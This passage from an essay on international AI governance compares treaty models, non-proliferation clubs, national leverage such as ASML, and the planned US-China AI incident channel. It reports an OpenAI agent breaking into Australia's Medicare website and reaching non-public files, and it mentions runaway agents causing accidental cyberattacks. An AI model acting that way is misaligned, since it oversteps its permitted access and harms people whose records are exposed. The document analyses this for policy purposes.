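| Development | Research guidelines, such as those for gene-splicing agreed at Asilomar in 1975 | Caps on the technology, which each state enforces at home | Inspections, as for chemical weapons |
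| Spread | Norms about what to publish | Export controls, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | One international body that holds the technology |
| Use | Professional standards | The EU AI Act | Regulation on the model of the World Trade Organization |

Professions can act quickly and know the subject. At Asilomar, in California, biologists agreed on safety measures for gene-splicing after pausing some of their own experiments. Such rules depend on people caring what their colleagues think, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect them to fail when breaking them brings great wealth or military advantage. Their own example now supports this, since in 2025 Google dropped the promise it had made after Project Maven not to develop AI for weapons.

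National laws are enforceable and work fairly well for regulating how AI is used. If France protects its citizens' privacy and the United States does not, the French still benefit. National laws work less well for regulating how AI is developed, because a country that restricts its own developers may fall behind one that doesn't.

For military AI, Emery-Xu and colleagues think the most feasible international option is a club in which the leading states keep the technology from spreading, agree on norms for using it, and give everyone else access to its benefits. A club needs less inspection than a cap on development, and it appeals to powerful states because it preserves their lead. They find no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful weapon that had no substitute. They argue that biological weapons do not count because the great powers already had nuclear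 ones. The same could be said of chemical weapons.

Open-weight models are a serious obstacle to such a club. Chinese companies publish the weights of their models to win users, and the best of these models are only months behind the closed American ones. The Chinese government could presumably order the companies to stop, but that would mean giving up a successful commercial strategy to protect an American lead. A narrower agreement, to withhold only models with a particular dangerous ability, would require China to give up less.

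Private ownership may make an agreement easier. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states often break treaties, while companies cannot ignore the law as freely, and even countries far behind in technology can impose billion-dollar fines on them. A government might also accept an outside monitor in a company more readily than in its own laboratories. Vaynman and Volpe are more worried about the commercial secrets a monitor would see. Both points seem right, and they suggest starting with duties that reveal little about how a model works, such as reporting accidents. This opportunity could close, because states will be far less willing to admit outsiders if they take over development or move it onto classified networks.

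### States without frontier developers

Most governments that joined an AI agreement would have no frontier developer to control. Srivastava and Bullock quote a French government commission, which warned in 2024 that the country's lag in AI "undermines our sovereignty", and an Indian minister who insisted on "our own sovereign AI". They distinguish between sovereignty over AI, which a state asserts by regulating foreign companies, and sovereignty through AI, which it gains by using the technology to govern. Using AI to govern often makes a state more dependent on those companies. Nvidia, which sells chips for AI infrastructure, promotes sovereign AI as a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure.

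Some of these states have leverage anyway. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands has some power to deny AI to others. Countries with large markets can make access conditional on safety standards, as the United States does when it bars airlines that do not meet its aviation standards. A small country would need to act with others to do the same, because a developer can do without one small market.

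A non-proliferation club would offer such countries access to models in return for not building their own. They would have reason to doubt the offer after June 2026, when the United States issued an order that cut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone abroad, without consulting the countries affected.

A government may be told little about what a firm's AI systems do. In 2026, the Australian government learned from OpenAI that one of the company's agents had broken into the Medicare website months earlier and reached non-public files.

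Australia is a close American ally with a capable intelligence service, so neither hostility nor lack of skill explains the delay. It could apply its own laws to OpenAI, but only once it knew about the intrusion. No treaty required the American government to monitor the company's agents or warn Australia, and the American government may not have known either. A rule like Article VI would have made the United States responsible for the intrusion and given it a reason to demand prompt reports from OpenAI. An agreement that only banned AI attacks on hospitals or health records might have made no difference, since nobody has suggested that OpenAI intended the intrusion.

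### The Security Council and the US-China channel

On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on AI's risks, the Associated Press reported. An Anthropic co-founder had done the same at the Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023. The Council can invite anyone to give it information, but briefers cannot vote and take on no obligations.

The Security Council can also order every state to pass laws, as it did in 2004 when Resolution 1540 required laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could require every state to make AI developers report serious accidents. The United States or China could veto it, however, and Donald Trump said in November that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi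 Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Two days after the briefing, at the end of a summit between Trump and Xi in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about incidents. American and Chinese teams had already discussed AI during trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The two governments' statements, as given in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House said both leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

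In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also spoke of keeping "human judgment firmly in command" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). These are confidence-building measures of the kind Horowitz and Scharre proposed, and they don't limit what either country may build.

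Neither the US nor China had said publicly by mid-November who would staff their planned AI incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They had not defined an incident either, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks. The channel would be most useful when the victim cannot tell which one occurred, because a government that mistakes a runaway AI agent for an attack may retaliate.

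The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents. A company has to notice an incident and tell its own government, which then has to tell the other government. A hotline speeds up only the last step. In the Australian case, the first two steps alone took months. The American-Soviet hotline of 1963 had less of this problem because the governments at each end commanded the missiles they were calling about.

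The United States has no general federal rule of this kind, only state laws. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, in some cases within an hour. That rule is better suited to companies that have been attacked than to companies whose AI agents have caused an attack.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip export controls. Xi called for more coordination on safety and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to the Chinese account, cooperation on AI would increase, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported. They expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami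 in December.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has a reason to refuse limits. A reporting duty would be easier to accept because neither country would have to slow down, and each could adopt one at home without waiting for the other.
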